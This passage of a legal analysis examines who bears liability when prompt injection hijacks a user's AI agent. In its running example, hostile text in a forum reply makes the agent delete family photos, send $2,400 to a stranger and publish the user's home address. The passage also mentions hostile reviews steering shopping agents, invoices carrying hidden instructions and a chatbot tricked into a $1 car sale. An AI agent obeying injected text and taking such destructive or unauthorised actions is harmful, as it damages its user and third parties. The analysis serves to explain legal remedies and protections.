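She will still probably not recover the $2,400 in tort unless she can prove that the vendor concealed a known danger, so she has a better chance of getting it back under her contract or through her bank. She has a reasonable chance of recovering the cost of restoring the photos, but little chance of compensation for their sentimental value. She and her sister will probably get nothing for the exposed address unless the exposure leads to serious further harm.

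Small claims court handles individual claims of up to $12,500 without lawyers, but proving a design defect may take expert evidence that costs more than Mara lost. Users harmed by the same flaw could share that expense.

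## Product liability and related duties of agent vendors in the European Union

In California, it is unsettled whether an agent is a product and whether deleted photos count as property, and Mara's claim against the vendor raises both questions. The European Union has largely removed both problems for new products by treating software as a product and making producers pay for destroyed private data. Its rules don't cover stolen money or breaches of privacy, so the Spanish Mara needs other claims for those losses.

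### When the new rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and keeps its rule that producers are strictly liable. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so it applies to a product first supplied on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this cutoff, replacing "after 9 December" in the Directive as first published.

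Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December. In late summer, the law firm survey Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found the 27 states at very different stages:

| Stage in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
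| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament was due to vote on the country's new product liability law on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The law has since passed and applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky (2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*) found no government bill in parliament as of 4 December.

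Spain will probably miss the deadline, and Mara couldn't then enforce the directive directly against the vendor, because the EU Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive doesn't by itself impose obligations on private parties. Spain's existing product liability rules, in Articles 128 to 146 of the consumer protection act (Carrasco Perera 2024), would still apply. Under *Marleasing* (1990), national courts must interpret such rules in line with a directive as far as the wording allows. The Spanish act defines a product as any movable good, which a judge could read to include software. It would be harder to read in presumptions that the act doesn't contain.

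If that failed, she could sue the Spanish state for the compensation she lost through the delay, under a principle the Court established in *Francovich* (1991), though few people would sue over the loss of a folder of photos.

### Older agents and later updates

The 1985 rules still apply to products placed on the market before the changeover. They don't mention software or data, and they exclude the first €500 of property damage. If they apply to Mara's agent, her claim for the photos is much weaker.

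The date a vendor placed an agent on the market can be hard to identify. The Directive defines it as when the product first became available in the Union. EU guidance on physical goods counts every individual item separately, so a kettle sold next week counts as new even if the model is old. Mara could argue that her copy of the agent was new when she installed it. The vendor would say that it runs a single online service, launched in 2025.

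An update can also bring an old agent under the new rules. Under Recital 40, a product counts as newly supplied when a software update, or the continuous learning of an AI system, substantially modifies it. If product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Giving a browser that only summarised pages the power to delete files and make payments would very likely qualify. A routine security patch would not, and replacing the underlying model might or might not. Because vendors release new models and features so often, most agents should come under the Directive before long, though the vendor and the victim may disagree about the date.

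The rest of this analysis assumes that the new rules cover Mara's agent and that Spain has adopted them.

### Who counts as the producer

Software is a product whether the vendor supplies it as a download or runs it in the cloud, and recital 13 mentions AI systems. Mara does not need to have paid for it, as long as the vendor supplied it in the course of business.

Information is not a product, as the Court of Justice had already decided in *Krone* (2021). In that case, a newspaper mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. A vendor could cite the ruling if its agent had only given Mara bad advice. The ruling is much less useful when the agent deleted her files, because the recital states that software can cause damage "through its execution". The hostile reply is also information, so neither the attacker nor the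 forum is a producer.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, even if a volunteer wrote the faulty part. This could matter for vendors that use freely downloadable models, which did far worse than the best closed ones in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues.

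Several companies may be liable to Mara at once:

- **The vendor**, including a company that puts its own brand on an agent someone else made.
- **The model developer**, if its model is a defective component that made the agent defective. It escapes if it proves that the fault lay in the design of the agent, for example in giving the model unrestricted power to delete files.
- **An importer or authorised representative in the Union**, if the vendor is based elsewhere.
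- **A distributor**, which may include an app store, if no responsible company in the Union is identifiable. It can avoid liability by naming one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

If several parties are liable for the same damage, each owes Mara the full amount. A business that runs an agent for its customers without changing or rebranding it isn't automatically a manufacturer, but it becomes one if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it.

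### Whether the agent is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so it doesn't matter whether Mara had read about prompt injection. Courts must consider how the vendor presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, and whether it met safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. According to Recital 32, a security vulnerability can make a product defective.

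The vendor will say that the public can't expect complete protection from prompt injection, since none exists. That is a serious argument against a claim that the agent should never have obeyed the reply. Mara should argue instead that even an agent that misreads a page should not be able to destroy files unrelated to its task. People can reasonably expect software that acts without supervision to at least move deleted files to a bin from which they can be recovered.

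The choice of defect matters more here than in California. The photos are the loss that the Directive clearly covers, and the unenforced $500 limit, her best evidence in California, has no bearing on them. To recover for the photos, she would have to prove a different defect.

A warning in the terms of service won't protect the vendor from liability for an otherwise defective agent, because under recital 31 information cannot make such a product safe. Under the same recital, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Even skipping past a warning and leaving the agent running overnight may therefore count as foreseeable use.

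Under the Directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so Mara can't win just by showing that a rival's model resisted more attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark. A later patch also doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. Without that rule, vendors would have a reason to delay patches.

### Getting the evidence

Mara doesn't have the agent's logs or the vendor's test results. Under Article 9, once she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. A screenshot of the empty folder and a copy of the agent's session history would help her meet that threshold. The vendor may have to compile documents that don't yet exist, and the court can require it to present technical material in an understandable form. Trade secrets don't excuse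 it from disclosure, although the court can restrict who sees them.

The vendor can also make requests, such as asking for records from Mara's computer to find out whether she had a backup or had deleted the photos herself.

Article 10 then offers her several presumptions, each of which the vendor may rebut:

| What Mara shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The vendor failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The agent was defective |
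| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The agent was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The agent was defective |
| The agent was defective, and this damage is typical of the defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever element she can't prove, or both |

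The Directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Mara would compare this to an agent that deletes family photos when she asked it for a washing machine. The vendor would reply that the bottle explodes without an attacker, whereas the agent ran exactly as built on hostile input. A court could accept either view, because reading a forum is plainly a foreseeable use, but the cause of the deletion isn't visible from the outside.

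The presumption for excessively difficult cases is therefore a useful fallback. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and Mara wouldn't have to explain how the model works or why that makes proof hard. She would still have to show that a defect is likely, so an unexplained loss of files isn't enough. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that courts will struggle to decide what counts as a defect in complex, adaptive systems. These presumptions make proof easier, but judges will still have to decide how much safety the public may expect.

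National versions may differ on this point. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" and questions whether the Directive allows that.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the Union. If a vendor violated one of these requirements, Mara could get the presumption of a defect, but most of the requirements apply only from 11 December 2027.

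The reporting duty in Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

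This duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the weakness on a real system without the owner's permission. A demonstration like Brave's attack on Comet wouldn't trigger it, since the researchers were not malicious and attacked no real victim. But if the vendor knew that the same hostile reply had hijacked another customer's agent two days before Mara's, it should have reported the attack and warned the people affected. Failing to do so would help Mara argue that the vendor was careless, although a missing report doesn't itself make an agent defective. Under Article 17, filing a report does not by itself increase a manufacturer's liability.

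From December 2027, manufacturers must base their designs on a cybersecurity risk assessment. Where applicable, they must supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit the ways attackers can reach them, and reduce the effects of a successful attack. Authorities are unlikely to apply the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities literally, because it depends on the risk assessment. A literal reading could keep every current agent off the market, since all of them are vulnerable to injections. The duty to reduce the effects of an attack is more useful to someone like Mara, since a recoverable bin reduces those effects. Products must also record relevant internal activity, although users can opt out. Under recital 46 of the Product Liability Directive, the same presumption of a defect applies if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires.

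The Act lists browsers as "important products", class I, so their manufacturers will have to follow recognised standards or certification schemes in full, or have an outside body assess the product. An AI browser such as Comet or Atlas fits this category, but a separate extension might not, because classification depends on a product's core function. The Act covers remote processing when it supports a product that the manufacturer supplies, but generally not standalone online services, so an agent that people use only through a website may fall outside it. The Product Liability Directive does not exclude agents on this ground.

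### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act describes Mara's problem well. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and it specifically mentions inputs designed to make a model err.

The rule does not cover her agent, because reading forums and shopping are not among the high-risk uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. The recruiter's software in David C's example of the doctored CV would probably count as high-risk, but Article 15 doesn't apply to it yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products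 is August 2028.

Breaching Article 15 could create a presumption that a product is defective, but the Product Liability Directive often doesn't cover the resulting losses. An applicant who loses a job to someone with a doctored CV suffers financial loss, and perhaps discrimination, neither of which triggers liability under the Directive. The applicant could use the breach as evidence in a negligence claim under national law. Article 15 is more useful in product liability claims over systems that could injure people if hijacked, such as one that controls a water supply.

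### What the vendor can answer

A producer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Lawyers call this the development risk, or state-of-the-art, defence. Researchers have published prompt injection attacks since 2022, so a vendor would struggle to use it against Mara. The vendor could argue that the defect is a weakness to one new form of wording, but her complaint is that a stranger's text can trigger an irreversible deletion, and the industry has known about that for years. The lack of a complete cure does not help the vendor either, because the defence covers only defects that no one could have discovered.

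The vendor also can't rely only on what researchers knew when it launched the agent. The relevant period continues for as long as the product stays under the manufacturer's control, and the ability to send updates is enough for control. A vendor that released an agent in January therefore has to keep up with attacks that researchers publish in June. The defence varies by country. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will keep it, except for genetic engineering products. Spain's present law excludes it only for medicines and food.

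Producers can normally also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they supplied the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence for software under their control, including where the problem is a missing update needed for safety. The vendors that declined to change their browsers after Zenity's demonstrations could not defend themselves by arguing that the attacks were newer than the product. The Directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but a vendor that leaves a dangerous weakness unfixed may have to pay for the resulting damage. If Mara negligently failed to install a security update that the vendor had offered her and that would have prevented the loss, the court could reduce her compensation or refuse it.

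The vendor can't use its terms of service to cap or exclude liability under the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with the bank JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause. The Directive helps only people who suffer a kind of damage it covers.

### The attacker's contribution

Under Article 13(1) of the Directive, the producer's liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. This leaves the vendor much less room than it has in California to argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, which is close to Mara's case.

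Suppose recovering the photos costs €900 and a court considers the attacker 80% to blame. The vendor still owes Mara the whole €900, and it bears the risk that nobody finds the attacker. The forum's six days of inaction don't reduce the sum either, because the rule covers omissions. The vendor may try to recover part of the money from the forum under Spanish law, and the researcher's notice would again be important evidence.

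Mara must first establish that the agent was defective. If it was as safe as the public is entitled to expect and a sophisticated attack still succeeded, the attacker alone is responsible. Vendors will therefore focus on disputing the defect, and a vendor whose agent asked before deleting anything and kept recoverable copies would have a good defence.

An injured user's own fault can reduce her award, for example if she ignored a clear and specific security alert. Giving an agent access to her files shouldn't count as fault if the vendor advertised the agent for that purpose.

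### The deleted photos

Under Article 6, the Directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Recital 20 gives files deleted from a hard drive as an example of destroyed data, so Mara doesn't have to argue that a photo is property.

She can recover the cost of restoring the files. If she has a free backup, the recital suggests that she has suffered no material loss. If the photos are gone for good, most of her loss is sentimental, and Article 6 covers that only as far as national law does. Spanish courts award damages for distress, called *daño moral*, and have wide discretion over the amount, so she has a better chance of compensation for that loss than she would in California.

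The Directive covers property that someone uses partly for work, such as a laptop, but not data that they use for work, even occasionally. If Mara sells prints of some of her photos, she probably can't claim for those files. A freelancer whose agent deleted a client's project would have no claim under the Directive.

### The stolen money

The Directive very probably doesn't cover the $2,400. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability, and Article 6 requires damage to or destruction of property. The transfer reduced what the bank owed Mara and increased what another bank owed someone else, which neither damaged nor destroyed property. ActuIA likewise concludes that the Directive doesn't make companies that sell agents liable for lost money.

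The record of Mara's balance correctly shows a payment that took place, and it belongs to a bank that uses it for business. Both facts weaken any argument by Mara that the agent corrupted data.

The Directive's boundary between destruction of data and pure economic loss can produce odd results. If an injection makes an agent delete the only copy of the key to someone's cryptocurrency wallet, the agent has destroyed private data, and Article 6 covers all material losses that follow, which arguably include the value of the inaccessible coins. If the agent instead sends the coins to a thief, as happened in the Grok and Bankr theft, the owner has lost the same amount, but it is probably pure economic loss, which the Directive does not cover.

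The Directive leaves national law intact, so Mara can still claim the money from the vendor under Article 1902 of Spain's Civil Code, just as she can from the forum. The missing spending limit is again her best evidence. But she has to prove that the vendor was careless, normally has one year to act instead of the Directive's three, and can't use the Directive's presumptions. The Directive's rule disregarding third parties' contributions doesn't apply either, so the vendor can again blame the attacker. Article 147 of the consumer protection act presumes that businesses providing services are at fault, but the act limits this regime to personal injury and material damage, so it may not cover money stolen from a bank account. Mara may find it easier to get the money back from her bank.

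### The exposed address

The Directive also leaves privacy infringements to other law, but Mara or her sister could claim for a covered injury caused by the exposure. For example, a stranger might find the house and attack one of them, or a doctor might diagnose an anxiety disorder that needs treatment. The Directive covers medically recognised psychological harm and doesn't require the injured person to have used the product, so the sister would have the same claim as Mara. Either would have to prove that the defect caused the injury.

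People seeking compensation for ordinary distress have to claim under Article 82 of the GDPR. They can claim from the controller or, in some cases, from a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf.

The better view is that the vendor is a controller for at least part of what happened, although it may argue that it merely processed data for Mara because she chose the task and supplied the address. The vendor decided which data the model receives, where the data goes and what safeguards apply, and the Court of Justice has defined "controller" broadly, most recently in *Russmedia*. Mara's private use of the agent doesn't protect the vendor either, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities but, under recital 18, still applies to companies that provide the means for them.

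The classification may matter less than it seems, because Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to take appropriate security measures, and a processor that breaks this duty is also liable under Article 82. The vendor has a better defence if the whole agent runs on Mara's computer and sends nothing back, because the vendor then doesn't process her data, and the GDPR imposes no direct duty on someone who only writes software.

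When a business deploys the agent, as the appliance shop does with its own shopping assistant, the business will usually be the controller and the vendor its processor. If both broke their duties, each can be liable for the full amount.

A 2023 Court of Justice judgment helps Mara with proof. Criminals had hacked Bulgaria's tax agency and published the data of millions of people. The Court held that a successful hack doesn't by itself show that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. The controller also can't avoid liability merely because criminals did the damage. An agent's vendor would have to explain why text on a forum could make the agent publish personal details without asking, and why it had no approval step for posts that contain the user's address, which would be cheap to add.

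The Bulgarian case also established that a person's well-founded fear that criminals will misuse their data can count as harm. The Court had earlier rejected any minimum level of seriousness for harm. Awards can still be small. In 2025, under similar rules for EU institutions, the EU's General Court awarded €400 to a man whose internet address the European Commission had allowed to reach Meta in the United States. Mara's case is more serious, because strangers could read where she lives. Her sister can also claim if the post made her identifiable, which is easier to show if it named the family.

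### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. The proposal would have let national law decide which losses qualify for compensation, so it could have helped victims recover stolen money in countries that compensate pure economic loss, such as Spain.

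Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, Mara would still have had to prove that the vendor breached a duty of care, because the directive would not have imposed strict liability. The court could then have presumed that the breach led to the agent's harmful behaviour, but if the agent was not a high-risk system, only where this link was excessively difficult to prove. The directive's rules on disclosing evidence applied only to high-risk systems. Mara's case concerns a missing spending limit, which makes causation easy to prove, so she has lost less from the withdrawal than someone whose claim depends on how a model reached a decision.

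The loss of the proposal may matter more to businesses, because only natural persons can claim under the Product Liability Directive. A rival seller who loses a sale when hostile reviews steer shoppers' agents has no claim under it and must rely on national law, with 27 different sets of rules on fault, proof and economic loss.

Some politicians want to revive AI liability rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and how to assign responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. But the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about reviving the rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. A new law would take years and probably wouldn't apply to losses that had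 already happened.

### The verdict on Mara's vendor in Spain

| Loss | Best claim against the vendor | Main difficulty | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Product Liability Directive | Valuing them, and Spain's late transposition | Good |
| $2,400 | Negligence, Civil Code Article 1902 | Proving carelessness and answering the attacker's role | Fair |
| Home address | GDPR Article 82 | Showing that the vendor processed the data, and proving harm | Fair, for a modest sum |

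Mara is better off in the EU than in California on all three losses, most clearly on the photos. That advantage depends on the new rules. If the 1985 regime covered the agent, she would have to rely mainly on negligence for the photos as well. Her sister can bring a GDPR claim if the post identified her, and a product liability claim if the exposure injured her.

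## The user or business that sent the agent: attribution, contracts and payments

Mara's claims for the $2,400 against the forum and the vendor are uncertain in Spain and weak in California, so she will probably turn to her bank. The bank may reply that the payment was her own because she let the agent into her account. Sellers and vendors can make a similar argument. It succeeds only where the law treats an agent's act as its user's act, and the test differs for purchases, hacking claims and bank transfers.

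### When an agent's act counts as the user's

Whether a human agent's act binds the principal (the person the agent acts for) depends on the agent's authority. Actual authority covers what the principal asked for, expressly or by implication. Mara asked for one washing machine at up to $500, so she gave no actual authority to send $2,400 to a stranger. Apparent authority protects outsiders by binding the principal if the principal's own words or conduct led them to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The attacker can't rely on it, because they wrote the instruction and knew that it didn't come from Mara.

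Software isn't an agent under agency law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent", but its official comments describe such a program as its user's tool.

Under section 14 of that Act, programs can make a contract even if no human looked at it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The comments give the example of a computer that orders stock within limits its owner has set, but they don't cover orders outside those limits. The federal E-SIGN Act doesn't settle this either, because it upholds contracts made by electronic agents only where other law attributes the agent's action to the person concerned.

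Suppose a hostile review had made Mara's agent buy a $2,400 machine from an honest shop. The shop sees an order from her account with her saved card and knows nothing about the $500 limit. A court would probably hold her to the purchase. Section 10 lets people cancel some mistaken orders, but only if they made the mistake themselves while dealing with somebody else's program. Her other defence is unilateral mistake, but if the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake, California courts release the buyer only when enforcing the sale would be unconscionable. The Spanish Mara has a simpler remedy, because EU consumers have 14 days to return most goods bought online, without giving a reason.

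A UN commission's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) addresses unexpected actions more directly. It attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system, but the other party can't rely on that action if it knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. An honest shop could therefore keep the sale, while a seller who had planted the hostile review could not. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

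Attribution matters less if Mara's sister sues her over the posted address, because the sister would have to prove that Mara was careless. Asking for a summary of a forum thread is hardly careless, though it might be if Mara had ignored a specific warning about that agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on who is acting when an AI agent acts is Amazon's suit against Perplexity over shopping by its Comet agent. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to give the agent an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's Penal Code § 502.

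On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site. The judge found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, regardless of what the customers had allowed (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*).

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on August 4. Its reasoning depended on which computers contact Amazon. Comet's agent sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser follows those instructions, and only that browser communicates with Amazon.

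The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean only people and organisations. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore treated the user as having accessed Amazon with the agent's help. The § 502 claim failed for the same reason, although that statute defines access more broadly.

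Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company was held liable for contacting Facebook's site on behalf of its users. The court distinguished that case because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. It also worried that Amazon's theory could turn ordinary people who shop with an AI browser into criminals. It found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing.

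Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case continued before the trial judge. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that its own servers' activity contradicted. If Amazon can show that those servers contacted its site directly, the August ruling will lose its factual basis.

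Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the evening before. Muse's users saw a notice saying that unauthorised agents violate the conditions Amazon's customers have accepted. Constantin observes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

### What the ruling means for a hijacked user

The August ruling doesn't establish that everything Mara's agent did counts as her own act, though a bank or vendor might cite it to argue that. The court was considering users who had told the agent to shop on Amazon, whereas Mara hadn't told hers to do anything like what the attacker wanted. A user whose hijacked agent broke into a stranger's account also wouldn't be guilty under the CFAA, because the statute requires intentional access.

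The ruling doesn't protect the vendor from negligence claims, because the court declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the agent's actions elsewhere, "including tort claims". Calling the agent a tool may even help Mara, because a tool sounds more like a product than a service does.

The result could also depend on the agent's design. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing a site. A developer whose agent runs entirely on its own servers is the obvious candidate.

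Users' main legal risk is breach of contract. In a footnote, the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, worries that people will break such terms by accident unless they check every site they visit. Hijacking makes this worse because an injection can send an agent to a site its user never chose, and breach of contract normally requires no intent. Still, one unwanted visit rarely causes a site any loss, so Mara is more likely to lose her account than to be sued.

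### Businesses that put agents to work

A business has more trouble than Mara disclaiming responsibility for its agent's actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly told him that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay. It pointed to the correct rule on its website and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected these arguments, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

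The decision binds no court, but its reasoning is easy to apply to other cases. Customers can't know which parts of a company's website are reliable, and the company chose to put the chatbot there. If a hostile review made an appliance shop's agent promise free delivery to an innocent customer, the shop would probably have to honour the promise or pay for the customer's loss.

A customer who had planted the instruction couldn't rely on *Moffatt*. In 2023 a man told a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he wrote, then got it to accept an offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet. Nobody could reasonably believe that the dealer had authorised the sale.

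A business may also lose its own money, for example if hidden text in an invoice makes its agent pay a fraudster. American consumer protection rules for bank transfers don't apply to business accounts. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the business generally bears the loss if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure. The business can avoid the loss by proving that the order didn't come from someone it had entrusted with payments or someone who got in through its own systems. That is hard to prove when its own agent sent the order.

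The vendor's indemnity is unlikely to cover losses from prompt injection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise to defend business customers against certain intellectual property claims, which are a different risk. Business contracts also usually cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. A deployer with bargaining power could ask for a separate indemnity for these losses, but the vendor will want conditions, such as requiring the deployer to keep payment limits switched on.

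Insurance has gaps too. General liability policies in the United States typically exclude lost data and don't cover stolen money. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard generative AI exclusions written by Verisk, a company that drafts model policy wording. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies.

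Crime insurance is more promising, although policies are written with human victims in mind. In *Ernst & Haas v. Hiscox* (2022), an employee paid false invoices after receiving emails that seemed to come from her boss. The insurer argued that she had authorised the payments, but the Ninth Circuit held that the policy could cover them because they resulted directly from the fraud. A business whose agent is tricked in a similar way can also argue that its loss resulted directly from fraud, unless the policy requires the fraudster to deceive an employee. The policy's definition of who must be deceived is worth checking before the business gives an agent access to its accounts.

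### What the vendor's terms leave for Mara

Mara's contract with her vendor could in principle get around the rule against recovering pure economic loss. In practice, the terms of the large vendors leave her little. The table compares their standard consumer terms and notices for American users as they stood in early 2026:

| Vendor | Responsibility for what the agent does | Cap on the vendor's liability | Where disputes go |
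|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user answers for all activity under the account | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Arbitration, with a 30-day opt-out and an exception for small claims |
| Anthropic | The user is responsible for the actions Claude takes | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | Courts in San Francisco |
| Google | A notice in Chrome makes the user responsible for Gemini's actions | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Courts in Santa Clara County |

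A user who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic, which is a tenth or less of what Mara lost. She would also need to identify a promise the vendor broke. The vendors supply these services "as is", so her best evidence would be a specific statement outside the terms, such as an assurance that the agent never exceeds a spending limit.

California law overrides parts of such terms. Civil Code § 1668 bars a company from exempting itself from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, and the state's supreme court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this also rules out caps on damages for wilful injury. The court still allowed companies to limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. The cap should therefore be unenforceable if the vendor concealed a working attack, but it will probably stand if the vendor merely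 built a poor product, unless a judge finds it unconscionable.

The arbitration clause is harder to avoid. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrides a California rule protecting consumers from clauses that ban class actions. This makes it difficult for thousands of users with the same $2,400 loss to share the cost of an expert. Mara can still use small claims court, and her sister isn't bound by the clause because she signed nothing.

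European law restricts these clauses much more. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive makes unfair standard terms unenforceable against consumers. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes inappropriate limits on a consumer's rights when the seller fails to perform, and clauses that force consumers into arbitration outside the ordinary legal rules. The Digital Content Directive also requires digital services to be as secure as consumers can reasonably expect, and vendors can't contract out of that. The Spanish Mara can normally sue in Spain whatever the terms provide. Like the waiver ban in the Product Liability Directive, these rules mostly protect consumers, so an appliance shop would be bound by the terms it signed.

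### Whether the transfer was "unauthorized" under Regulation E

In the United States, Regulation E makes the bank bear most of the loss from an "unauthorized" electronic transfer from a consumer's bank account. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave access to, unless she had told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the official commentary, a consumer who lends her card to a relative bears the whole loss if the relative spends more than she allowed.

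The bank will compare Mara's agent to that relative. The comparison is imperfect because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and a program is neither. Someone else must therefore have initiated the transfer, and the result depends on whom a court chooses:

| Who initiated the transfer | What follows |
|---|---|
| Mara, using a tool | The transfer was authorised, and the bank owes her nothing |
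| The vendor, to which she gave access | The exclusion applies, and the bank owes her nothing |
| The attacker | The transfer was unauthorised, and the bank must refund it |

The bank can cite *Amazon v. Perplexity* for the first answer, but the third is better. If malicious software on Mara's laptop had logged in and moved the money, few people would argue that owning the laptop meant she had initiated the transfer. Here, too, the attacker chose the amount and the recipient and used her software. She never gave the attacker access, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

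The bank's strongest reply is that people who send money themselves after a fraudster tricks them usually have no claim under Regulation E. The bank can argue that the agent stands in for Mara, so tricking the agent counts as tricking her. But the rule for tricked customers depends on their having decided to pay, and Mara made no decision about this payment. No American court appears to have ruled on the point.

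Banks currently seem to take a less favourable view. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes Aaron Painter, head of the security company Nametag, saying that if a customer authorises AI to act, "the banks view it as your responsibility". Painter was discussing agents in general, and a bank's view doesn't determine what the regulation means. The law requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised. It also voids any contract term that waives the consumer's rights, so a bank can't use its terms to make customers bear every loss their agents cause.

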